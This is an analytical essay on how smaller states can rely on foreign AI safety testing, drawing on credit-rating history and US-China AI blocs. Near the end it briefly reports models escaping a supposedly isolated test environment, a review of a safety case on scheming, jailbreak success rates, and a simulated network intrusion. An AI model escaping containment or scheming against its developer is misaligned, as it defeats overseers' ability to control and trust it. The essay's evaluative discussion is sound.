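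1. An evaluator has good reasons to believe that a model can help someone make a nerve agent.
2. An official in another country doesn't have those reasons and might not understand them.
3. The official does have good reasons to believe that the evaluator knows what it is doing and is honest.
4. The official can therefore reasonably believe the finding, even though the official's own reasons are about the evaluator and not about nerve agents.

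An official who insisted on judging a technical question alone would usually do worse than one who relied on experts, since an amateur's view of chemistry, for example, is cruder than a chemist's. Experts also rely on one another. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment.

If Hardwig is right, a state isn't irrational merely for believing a foreign laboratory. The difficulty is finding good reasons to trust the evaluator. Hardwig thought a layperson's trust in an expert was always partly blind.

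### What a ministry can look at

Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, was more hopeful. In 2001 he listed five kinds of evidence that a non-expert can use when experts disagree. Suppose UK AISI reports that a new American model can break into company networks by itself, and the developer says the danger is small. A Kenyan ministry has to decide whether to warn the country's banks. It could consider:

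- The arguments on each side. An official who can't follow the technical details may still notice that one side answers objections and the other ignores them. A layperson can also understand why it matters that CAISI chose its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results. But a skilled debater can also sound convincing while being wrong.
- Whether other experts agree. This helps only if they reached their views separately. If three governments repeat UK AISI's finding, the ministry still has one test.
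- What other experts think of the evaluator. AI testing has no equivalent of a medical licence, but the ministry could ask computer scientists at a Kenyan university whether the methods look sound.
- The evaluator's interests. Officials may be better at this than at anything else on the list, because they understand contracts and trade deals.
- The evaluator's track record. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it arrives when the astronomer said it would. AI evaluators make fewer predictions that outsiders can check. If nobody uses a model to make a weapon, the warning may have been mistaken, or people may have acted on it.

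The ministry could build a partial track record for a foreign evaluator from its results on open-weight models, because other evaluators can retest those. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.3 hold up fairly well. But this is mostly evidence of competence, since an evaluator could measure Chinese open-weight models accurately and still be lenient with a closed American one.

Some philosophers object that using Goldman's list well takes expertise that the non-expert lacks. An official has to know something about AI to tell a good answer from an evasive one. The objection is fair, but a ministry needs much less expertise to read a test report critically than to run the test. Three or four capable people could do a lot of the reading for a small government. A government without even that many has to rely mostly on the evaluator's reputation.

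### Four things that make dependence harmful

Relying on foreign judgement can be rational and still leave a state badly off, just as a villager may be right to trust the only doctor in the district but would be better off with two. Four conditions make this dependence worse.

Relying on foreign judgement becomes harmful, first, when a country has no means of checking it. EU countries could have tested Volkswagen's diesel cars on their own roads, so their failure to do so was partly a choice. Kenya can't test a closed American model with its safeguards removed unless the developer agrees.

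A state is also worse off if it has no alternative source of judgement. Aviation regulators could turn to European regulators when they lost confidence in the FAA. When UK AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to Mythos, a government that distrusted the institute had no comparable report to read instead.

Having no say in which questions foreign evaluators study matters even when their answers are accurate. Kenya can raise its priorities in the Network, but UK AISI doesn't have to act on them.

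Finally, a state may be unable to stop relying on another country's judgement. EU countries couldn't refuse a car that Germany had approved, whereas the EU's aviation regulator could stop relying on the FAA. It is legally easy to stop relying on foreign AI testing, but a ministry that stopped reading UK AISI's reports would often just have less information.

These conditions are most harmful in combination. A country that can't check a finding can manage if several independent evaluators have published on the same model. But if it has only one source and has written that source's results into its own law, a failure by that source would cause serious harm.

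States may also let their own skills decline once someone else does the judging. No one appears to have measured whether this is happening in AI testing, and most governments had few such skills to begin with.

### How a credit rating works

Moody's, S&P and Fitch, known as the big three, are private companies with headquarters in New York, though Fitch also has one in London. They grade governments on a scale of about 20 steps, called notches, from AAA down to default. Investors call grades of BBB− and above "investment grade" and lower ones "junk".

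Analysts at a credit rating agency start with figures such as a country's income per person, growth, inflation, debt and past defaults. They also assess its political institutions and usually meet officials from its finance ministry and central bank. They then propose a grade, but a committee makes the decision and can choose a different grade from the one the figures alone would support.

*The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings*, by Fuchs and Gehring, found that a country's economic and political characteristics, which anyone can look up, explained 86% of the variation in sovereign credit ratings. The rating committee's judgement matters most near a threshold, where a single notch can move a country from investment grade to junk.

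A lower credit rating makes lenders demand more interest from a government. Many pension and mutual funds are allowed to buy only investment-grade bonds, so a country that falls below investment grade loses some of its lenders. A government's rating also tends to limit the ratings of companies based in its country. UNDP's *The Credit Rating Effect On Development* adds that foreign firms may treat the rating as a signal when deciding where to invest.

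Ratings don't always move interest rates much, though, because lenders may already know the bad news. *Reducing the Cost of Finance for Africa* (Assa and Gevorkyan, 2023), a report for the UN Development Programme, cites research on African governments' Eurobonds, which are bonds issued in foreign currencies. The research found that rating changes had little effect on new Eurobonds' interest rates, partly because agencies announce their decision dates in advance and markets adjust early. The exceptions came in 2017, when Namibia and South Africa lost their investment-grade status.

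### What African governments object to

The African Union argues that the big three credit rating agencies give African countries unfairly low grades. It has criticised their economic methods and suggested that cultural and language differences keep them from judging African borrowers objectively. Governments have also objected to unsolicited ratings, which an agency publishes without the country's request. A government can't prevent these ratings by refusing to hire the agency.

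Fear of a downgrade can also affect policy. Assa and Gevorkyan report that some governments hesitated to apply for debt relief from international lenders during the pandemic because they expected the rating agencies to downgrade them for it. If so, the agencies influenced a decision about public spending without issuing a rating.

Misheck Mutize, who has advised the AU on credit ratings, makes a different complaint in allAfrica's *Flawed Credit Ratings in Africa* (2026). He points out that the three agencies often disagree about African borrowers, and argues that very large gaps suggest inaccurate analysis. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with the claim that the agencies share a prejudice against Africa, which should push all three grades down together.

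allAfrica's *African Union Launches First Regional Credit Rating Agency* (2026) reports that 23 African economies have no credit rating from the big three agencies. It also says that the agencies reject the charge of systemic bias. They have generally replied that they apply the same published criteria to every country. This is a good answer to the charge that they have separate rules for Africa, but a weaker one to the charge that analysts use their discretion differently, because the criteria leave room for judgement.

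### Where the $74.5 billion comes from

Assa and Gevorkyan put the cost of "idiosyncrasies" in African ratings at $74.5 billion. They first compared the big three agencies' grades with scores from Trading Economics, a data company that rates countries by formula from 0 to 100. If a country is graded AA+, which corresponds to scores from 91 to 95, but the formula gives it 97, they count it as underrated by two points.

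They then estimated how ratings relate to borrowing, using two equations of roughly this form:

interest rate = a + b × (income per person) + c × (rating)

amount borrowed = d + e × (size of economy) + f × (rating)

They used these equations to work out what interest rate each country would pay, and how much more it could borrow, if its rating rose by one notch. S&P rated Botswana BBB+. The first equation predicted an interest rate of 5.8% at that grade and 5.2% at A−, about 11% lower. Botswana's bonds actually yielded 7%, so the same proportional cut would lower the yield to 6.2% and save $72 million over the life of the bonds. The second equation implied that Botswana could also borrow another $103 million.

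Adding up the countries gives these totals:

| Type of bond | Interest saved over the bonds' life | Extra borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Local currency (13 countries) | $14.2 billion | $30.9 billion |
| Dollars or euros (16 countries) | $13.8 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Total | $28.1 billion | $46.4 billion |

More than 60% of the "cost" is therefore money that governments didn't borrow. They may have missed good investments, but they would have had to repay those loans with interest, so not all of that money is a loss.

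The interest figure covers many years. Dividing each country's saving by the average maturity of its bonds gives a combined total of roughly $3 billion a year. People who quote the estimate often miss this. At the launch of Africa's own rating agency, a senior UN official, Hanan Morsy, put the cost of persistent risk premiums at about $75 billion "annually in excess interest payments", according to UNECA's *Africa launches credit rating agency to address financing challenges* (2026). If she was using the UNDP figure, as seems likely, she overstated the yearly interest by a factor of about 25. Brookings' *Making Africa's credit ratings more objective* is closer, with over $24 billion in interest and over $46 billion in forgone lending, though these add up to less than the total it quotes.

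A bigger problem is that Assa and Gevorkyan estimated the savings from the same one-notch upgrade for every country, including Zambia, which had defaulted on its foreign debt in 2020, regardless of the gap they had found between each country's rating and the formula's score. The same calculation would produce a large cost of "underrating" in almost any region, because nearly every government would pay less interest with a better grade. The equations also can't show that a higher rating causes lower interest, since a country with sound finances tends to have both.

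The estimate is best read as the value of one extra notch, not as evidence of prejudice. The study behind it attributes the deviations to inconsistent methods and expressly distinguishes itself from research on bias. A Japanese-language summary, UNDP's *アフリカにおける借入コストの低減* (2023), describes the deviations as unsystematic and notes that one agency underrates some African countries that another overrates.

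### Do agencies favour their own countries?

Fuchs and Gehring tested for favouritism much more convincingly than earlier researchers, who had mostly studied the American agencies. That focus makes it hard to tell a bias towards the United States from a correct view of its strengths. Fuchs and Gehring collected monthly ratings of up to 143 governments from January 1990 to June 2013, issued by nine agencies based in six countries: the United States, Canada, Germany, Japan, China and Cyprus.

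"The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings" tests whether a credit rating agency rates its home country higher than other countries with similar economies and politics. On average, agencies rated their home countries 0.95 notches higher on the rating scale. From September 2008, when the financial crisis deepened, the gap was 1.7 notches. The result held in comparisons of different agencies' ratings of the same country at the same time, which rules out explanations such as the dollar's special role in world finance.

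The differences between individual agencies could be much larger. In 2013, Moody's gave the United States its top grade, while Dagong, a Chinese agency, rated it five notches lower.

The researchers found only weak evidence that agencies favoured their governments' allies, and none that they favoured their country's main export markets. They did find that agencies gave somewhat higher ratings to countries to which their home country's banks had lent heavily.

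Language mattered more. After September 2008, a country that shared an official language with the agency's home country was rated about 0.8 of a notch higher than a comparable country that didn't. Among countries with different languages, those whose languages were more closely related to the home country's also got higher ratings. When Fuchs and Gehring took language into account, the home country's remaining advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

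The researchers think trust explains the effect better than the possibility that agencies know more about countries whose language they speak. Having a local office didn't reduce the effect, and agencies seemed slower than foreign ones to react to changes at home. For the German agency Feri, the effect of language was no longer significant once the researchers included survey data on how much Germans trusted people from other European countries. Analysts who trust a country's people seem to judge the same figures more favourably. This evidence on trust comes from one agency and a limited set of countries, so it is suggestive at most.

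If trust also affects AI testing, an American evaluator could underrate the risks of an American model without White House pressure, because its staff know the developer's engineers and believe their assurances. Rules against political interference wouldn't do much to prevent that.

Governments have also clashed with agencies that downgraded them. Two weeks after the small American agency Egan-Jones cut its rating of the United States in 2012, the US securities regulator brought a case against the agency over its earlier application for official recognition. S&P claimed that a $5 billion government lawsuit over its mortgage ratings was retaliation for its 2011 downgrade of the United States, but acknowledged when it settled in 2015 that it had found no evidence of this.

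### Is there a separate penalty for Africa?

Fuchs and Gehring also tested whether agencies gave lower ratings to countries whose people differed more, ethnically and racially, from the agency's home population, and found no such effect. In 2018, A. Talha Yalta and A. Yasemin Yalta tested the big three agencies for regional bias. They found a strong bias in favour of the United States but no sign of bias against other regions.

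African governments may still be treated differently from others. Most Africans grow up speaking languages unrelated to English, so a preference for familiar languages could lower their countries' ratings, as it could lower Japan's or South Korea's. An earlier study by Derya Gültekin-Karakaş, Mehtap Hisarcıklılar and Hüseyin Öztürk found that agencies favoured rich countries beyond what their economies justified. That bias would hurt most of Africa, along with Bolivia and Bangladesh.

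Investors may also be biased. Assa and Gevorkyan cite a study in which African governments paid 2.9 percentage points more on Eurobonds than their economies and credit ratings seemed to warrant. If that is right, much of the problem lies with lenders, and fairer ratings wouldn't fix that part.

Counting defaults is another way to look for a penalty. If agencies underrate African governments, those governments should default less often than others with the same grade. Zambia, Ghana and Ethiopia all stopped paying some foreign debts between 2020 and 2023, so recent defaults give no obvious sign that agencies were warning investors away from safe borrowers. But governments default too rarely for a few cases to settle the question, and a downgrade can help push a struggling country into default.

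### Africa's own agency

The AU's answer is the Africa Credit Rating Agency (AfCRA), which opened in Mauritius on 7 October 2026. In 2017, the AU had asked its governance body, the African Peer Review Mechanism, to help members deal with rating agencies, and the new agency took almost a decade to set up. Its interim head, Sifiso Falala, founded a South African firm that has already rated Ghana, Uganda and South Africa, according to allAfrica's *African Union Names Sifiso Falala Interim CEO of Credit Rating Agency* (2026). As of early December, AfCRA doesn't appear to have published a rating.

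Critics ask whether the Africa Credit Rating Agency (AfCRA) amounts to Africa "marking its own homework", as Peter Fabricius puts it in allAfrica's *Can an African Credit Rating Agency Overcome Investor Scepticism?* (2026). The agency's founders have tried to prevent that. Private investors fund it, and governments can't own shares, according to Xinhua's *AU-mandated Africa Credit Rating Agency officially launched in Mauritius* (2026). But whoever owns the shares, investors will remember that the AU, whose members AfCRA will rate, created the agency partly because it thought their ratings were too low.

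The big three rating agencies have a conflict of interest too, since most of the governments they rate pay them. Fuchs and Gehring found no sign that governments got better ratings when they had requested them, so payment alone may not do much harm in sovereign ratings. AfCRA's founding purpose is a more serious problem for its credibility than its income.

If AfCRA rated every African government a notch higher than the big three do, investors could subtract a notch, and nobody's borrowing costs would change. AfCRA would be more persuasive if it sometimes gave a lower grade than Moody's and turned out to be right. That takes time, and Scope Ratings, a Berlin agency founded in 2002, had to wait until 2023 for the European Central Bank to accept its ratings when lending to banks. Dagong's experience is a warning. It gave China a higher grade than its own treatment of other countries seemed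 to justify, American regulators refused to recognise it in 2010, and in 2018 China's regulators suspended it for a year for selling consulting services to companies it rated.

Investors will decide whether the new agency matters, as Orucho (2026) argues in *Investors will have the final say on Africa's new credit rating agency*. They are likely to be sceptical of its grades for countries that the big three already cover. It could be more useful in the 23 unrated economies, where a careful report may tell lenders something new even if the agency's grades are generous. UNECA reports that Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, the AU Commission's chairperson, said the agency must stay independent to win investors' confidence and wouldn't significantly lower Africa's borrowing costs by itself.

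In a less ambitious effort, the African Development Bank began a programme in November 2026 to train and advise governments on dealing with the existing credit rating agencies and giving them better information, according to allAfrica's *AfDB Launches Initiative to Strengthen Africa's Sovereign Credit Rating Capacity* (2026). This gives governments more of a voice without asking investors to trust a new institution.

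### Relying states are more like investors

An important difference between credit ratings and AI evaluations is who or what gets judged. Moody's judges Ghana, which suffers if the judgement is too harsh, while UK AISI judges a model and Ghana reads the result. In AI testing, the parties most like African borrowers are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, whose models foreign institutes grade whether or not the developers ask for it.

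A state that relies on AI tests is more like an investor who relies on credit ratings than a government that receives one. Investors are harmed when a rating is too high, and they are less likely to complain. A government that thinks its rating is too low can object publicly right away, while an investor may not notice an inflated rating until the borrower defaults. The lack of public complaints from relying states about lenient AI tests is therefore poor evidence that the tests are strict.

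Relying on credit ratings harmed investors in mortgage securities. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006, according to the US government's inquiry into the financial crisis. In 2007 a German bank, IKB, bought $150 million of top-rated notes tied to American mortgages and lost almost all of it within months. The rating agencies' main conflict of interest was commercial, because the banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere.

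Regulators had made the damage worse by writing ratings into their rules. A bank could hold less capital against a top-rated security, so it had a reason to buy one and little reason to examine it closely. In 2010 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, urged governments to remove ratings from their rules where possible and to make lenders do more analysis of their own. Congress ordered American regulators to do the same that year. Governments considering writing foreign AI results into law could learn from this, especially if they plan to drop their own review afterwards.

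In some ways, investors using credit ratings were better placed than a ministry reading an AI report. They could compare ratings from three agencies, watch bond prices for signs that others disagreed, and learn from regular defaults. A ministry may have only one report on a closed model, no market price to compare it with, and no past disaster to learn from.

An African AI evaluator would have less of a conflict of interest than AfCRA, which investors doubt because it will grade the governments that wanted it. African governments have very little money or prestige invested in the leading AI developers, so a testing institute in Nairobi would have few obvious reasons to favour OpenAI or DeepSeek. It would, however, struggle to hire staff and to get access to closed models.

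## Must smaller states choose between American and Chinese AI testing?

A smaller state can use both American and Chinese AI tests, since it can read the results each side publishes and run the free testing software each provides. It may have to choose between American and Chinese chips, investment and alliances, and in 2026 US officials drafted a letter telling countries to do so. That choice affects testing indirectly, because a government can download and test many leading Chinese models but needs the developer's help to test a closed American one thoroughly.

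### What the United States and its partners offer

Published test results are the most useful thing a third country gets from the American side, and it can get them without joining anything. A Brazilian official can read UK AISI's findings on GPT-5.5 and the US institute's findings on GLM-5.2. Free software is also available, including Inspect, a program for building and running evaluations that UK AISI released as open source in 2024, and Moonshot, a similar toolkit from Singapore. But the institutes keep their best test questions private, and developers give few governments safeguard-free versions of closed models.

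The International Network of AI Safety Institutes offers its members a little more. Its 2024 *Mission Statement* provides for joint tests, shared results and technical tools for countries "at all levels of development", but it qualifies these plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has to share anything. Kenya has still gained something from membership, because in a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili.

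American export programmes offer the use of AI systems, which does not in itself include permission to test them. President Trump's July 2025 export order requires sellers to include security measures but gives the buyer no right to evaluate the model.

The broadest American programme is Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI systems and critical minerals. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a looser statement on AI that commits them to favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A signatory that later wanted to require developers to submit to testing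 might therefore face American complaints.

Pax Silica members can share in investment projects, but the coalition has produced "few tangible outcomes to date", Bean writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The criticism carries some weight because Bean supports the initiative. The projects under way include a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot in Panama's ports to speed up and track shipments of chips and minerals, neither of which helps a government find out whether a model is dangerous.

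### What China offers

China has no single government institute like UK AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country abroad, is a group of universities, laboratories and state research bodies. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a report in English in July 2025 on the dangers of Chinese and American models, including hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, and self-replication. The laboratory found that none of the models had crossed its "red lines". It also runs OpenCompass, a free testing platform. The laboratory trains its own models, so a state relying on its tests has the same reason to ask whether they are lenient as it does with an American evaluator's.

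The tests that Chinese law requires serve a different purpose. A company must pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A Malaysian ministry that adopted this test would learn a lot about how well a model avoids subjects Beijing dislikes, but very little about whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent.

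China also wants other countries to test models with it. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and evaluation capacity. The initiative doesn't appear to have published any joint results.

The same month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its functions include harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, by which time WAICO had 38 founding members, according to a Chinese foreign ministry statement reported in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*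 (2026).

WAICO hasn't given its members much yet. Veronika Blablová, an expert in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks it mostly brings together projects that China was already running with individual countries, and notes that little is known about its funding. TechFeed reports that President Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. That would be seven or eight people per country each year if the places were spread evenly across the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries. China hasn't made clear how many would learn to test models.

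Even so, many governments may value training more than test reports. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before a July 2026 UN meeting on AI, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

| What a third country can get | From the US, UK and the Network | From China |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Public reports on American and Chinese models | Some public reports on both |
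| Tools | Inspect and Moonshot, free | OpenCompass, free |
| Access to models | Use of closed models as a customer, and a few open-weight models | The weights of many leading models |
| Training | A planned programme with Stanford | 5,000 places over five years |

### The letter telling countries to choose

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that Washington was preparing to tell countries to pick a side. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) attributed the plan to the White House, but the document Reuters had seen was a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement.

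Officials wrote in the draft that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They said countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft didn't name China, but an anonymous US official confirmed that countries joining Beijing's organisation would be excluded from the American one. The passages Reuters published don't mention evaluations and would not stop a country from reading a Chinese test report.

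Kazakhstan seems to have prompted the letter. It has large reserves of critical minerals, and it joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. In mid-September it was still the only country in both, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. Five days after that report, an American diplomat said that relations with Kazakhstan had never been stronger (Kemelova 2026, *‘Our Relationship With Kazakhstan Has Never Been Stronger,’ US Consul General Says*). As of early December there is no public sign that the State Department sent the letter or expelled anyone.

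The leak may have had an effect anyway. Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Tanzania, signed the WAICO agreement on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37, and only one more country had signed by November. The American threat may have deterred others, or most interested countries may already have joined.

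In November ten countries signed a further agreement on protecting sensitive technology, the San Francisco Declaration. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Kazakhstan didn't sign, but neither did Germany or most other members of Pax Silica, so its absence doesn't look like a punishment.

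The United States hasn't avoided every AI arrangement that includes China, either. On 2 September, Chinese and American representatives both joined a G20 statement on emerging technologies, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

### What individual states have done

| State | Pax Silica | WAICO | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
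| India | Yes | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | No |
| Brazil | No | Yes | No |
| Malaysia | No | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Not known to be a member | Not known to be a member | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | No |

These memberships make the division look sharper than it is. Singapore tests models with the British and American institutes, and Bean lists Temasek, Singapore's state investor, among the proposed backers of a Pax Silica fund. But in November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme built the latest version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Earlier versions had used American models.

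The UAE has done something similar. Its leading AI company, G42, gave up Chinese equipment to work with American firms, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. A year later, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model also built on Qwen. The assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, described the country's aim as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). He spoke two weeks after Washington cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. Oman, another Gulf state, joined WAICO.

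Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026) reports that India signed the Pax Silica declaration in February 2026. India has been wary of both American and Chinese suppliers. In January 2025 its finance ministry told staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. The same week, the technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's open-weight models on Indian servers, which would keep users' data in the country.

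Malaysia's case shows that American pressure can influence a country without making it formally choose a side. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei's chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. That July Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips, which Washington feared were reaching China. A year later it became a founding member of WAICO, according to TV BRICS's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation* (2026).

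Brazil was another founding member, and is also developing its own ability to evaluate AI. CEPA counts it among the countries with an AI safety institute, and CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank, had published a detailed design for one in *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*. Kenya has kept the most distance from both blocs. Reports on WAICO's membership name Ethiopia, South Africa, Tanzania and Togo but not Kenya, though they don't list every member. Huawei built a national data centre in Kenya with a Chinese loan, and Microsoft and G42 announced plans for another in 2024.

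None of these governments appears to have chosen its suppliers or alliances based on who tests AI models best. This fits Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, in which researchers at Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment report that debates about AI sovereignty in many such countries are about dependence and economic exploitation, and rarely about shared dangers such as biological weapons.

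### What research on middle powers adds

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, offers a more ambitious account of what states between the two powers could do. Nobody fully understands how large AI models reach their answers, and neither the United States nor China can verify what the other claims about its models. Tran argues that power therefore passes to whoever runs trusted audits and certificates, and that capable "swing states" could do this for both sides. The paper compares South Korea, Singapore and India, and identifies three strategies:

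- delaying commitments while keeping ties to both powers;
- siding with one power on some matters only;
- helping to reconcile the rules of different blocs.

If Tran is right, Singapore could test an American and a Chinese model in the same way and publish results that both governments took seriously. But Tran develops a theory from three cases and doesn't measure whether these strategies changed what either power did. The three countries also have technical skills and bargaining power that Kenya lacks. All three have since signed the San Francisco Declaration, which may make it harder to persuade Beijing that they are neutral.

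Schwab and colleagues' study of twenty middle-power jurisdictions is better evidence of what governments have written down. The researchers read laws, guidance and strategies, and recorded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting, as well as confirmed gaps. Local experts helped check the findings. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions covered at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers, and Brazil and Chile were legislating ahead of several G7 members.

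These results suggest that most middle powers haven't legally committed to anyone's tests, so they could still change evaluators easily. However, the study counts written rules without measuring enforcement, and it doesn't record whose test results officials read or which bloc a country favours. It is also a working paper, and the researchers are still revising its dataset.

### One side, both or neither

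A state that joins one side may get access to more sensitive material. Private warnings, working jailbreaks and unreleased models are dangerous if they leak, so a government will share them only with partners it trusts. Washington is unlikely to give such material to a country that shares technical work with Beijing, and Beijing has the same reason for caution. For a state with a capable institute, such as Singapore, this is a strong argument for staying close to the United States and Britain.

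But loyalty to the United States doesn't guarantee access, since the June 2026 export ban applied to Britain as well as to Kazakhstan. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer calls Pax Silica overdue but asks whether countries should rely on Trump policies that may not last. In the CEIAS collection, Blablová writes that American policy has changed so quickly that China might now seem the more predictable partner.

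Joining both gives a country some insurance if one cuts it off. It also lets officials learn from two groups of experts, and gives each power a reason to improve its offer. But a state in both may get only shallow cooperation from each. Kazakhstan may have escaped punishment because the United States wants its minerals, and most countries have less to bargain with. The Stanford and Carnegie researchers also warn that such leverage may work only once, since the other side will then look for different suppliers.

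A government that stays out of both the American and Chinese systems is free to criticise either. The most ambitious version of this approach is a "third stack", in which middle powers would build on open models and combine their purchasing power. The Stanford and Carnegie researchers consider this possible but doubt that enough countries would cooperate, and they expect Washington to offer individual members better terms if they leave. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) proposes more modest joint work among developing countries.

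Complete self-reliance would be worse for most states. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, points out that few states have the energy, data and skilled people to build their own AI systems, and fears that national programmes would favour military uses over health and education. These objections apply much less to testing, because a country can stay out of both blocs, buy foreign models and still employ ten people to evaluate them.

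Loose ties to both the United States and China seem best for most states that only want to know whether models are dangerous, as long as Washington does not enforce its threat. These states are unlikely to get pre-release access from either power, so they have little to lose by hedging.

### How the choice of supplier affects what a state can check

The claim that countries must choose between the two sides predates the letter. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (May 2025) described American efforts to make other countries choose between American and Chinese technology. Countries do face this pressure over chips and security partnerships. With test results, a state would be forced to choose only if it wrote one side's tests into its law and the other side refused to accept them, for example because WAICO had adopted standards that conflicted with American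 ones.

A more practical problem arises when a government buys a model. Suppose Kenya's health ministry is choosing between a closed American model and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi's weights take up roughly 600 gigabytes, so they just fit on eight AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting those chips for a week at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $4,000. A university in Nairobi could then test the model in Swahili, try to break its safeguards and repeat the tests a year later on exactly the same version.

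The university could ask the American model the same medical questions through an ordinary account, but it couldn't remove the filters or count on having the same version a year later.

A model that is easier to check isn't necessarily safer. UK AISI or the US institute may already have tested the American model more thoroughly than the university could test Kimi, and CAISI found that common jailbreaks worked far more often on some Chinese models than on American ones. A team that can download a model still needs to know how to test it. The team also can't easily learn what data the developer used, or rule out a hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

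The difference between American and Chinese suppliers could also shrink. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* notes that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its leading models. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, though the draft exempts those already released as open source, AsiaOne reported. Some American companies also publish open-weight models, which a buyer could test itself while keeping its American supplier.

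A government that prefers a closed model could ask for testing rights in the contract. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, and a large customer such as India might get similar terms. Kenya would probably need to buy together with its neighbours to have much chance of getting them.

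## Is a possibly biased foreign test better than no test?

A possibly biased foreign test is usually better than none if the government using it allows for the bias. An evaluator that goes easy on a firm misses many flaws, but the flaws it does report are probably real. The test does harm when a government trusts a lenient evaluator's clean verdict and permits something dangerous it would otherwise have restricted.

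### What a government can choose from

Suppose Ghana's government is considering an AI agent, built on a closed American model, to help run its benefit payments. If the government decides without any test, it might turn the agent down because nobody has checked it. Poor families could then wait longer for their money, and the government would reject good models along with bad ones.

A government without a foreign test could read the developer's own safety report. Developers know their models best, and they sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its tests had escaped an environment the company believed was isolated and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). But a developer has more to lose from a bad result than any government does. The *Preliminary Report*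 (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 40 experts convened by the UN, finds that the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods, and that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share.

An honest report can also prove less than it appears to. Google DeepMind argued that one of its models was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developer), based partly on 11 tests of whether the model understood its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that nine of the 11 tested essentially the same ability, noticing that a task couldn't be finished without changing a settings file. Outsiders could spot this only because DeepMind had published its reasoning.

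The government could read a foreign evaluator's report instead. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, shows how useful one can be. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A Ghanaian bank can learn from this that anyone with enough computing power may soon be able to attempt such an attack.

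Finally, the government could check how the model behaves where Ghanaians would use it. The UN panel notes that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that a scam in East Africa might involve mobile money and a local language. A tester in London may never try that. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

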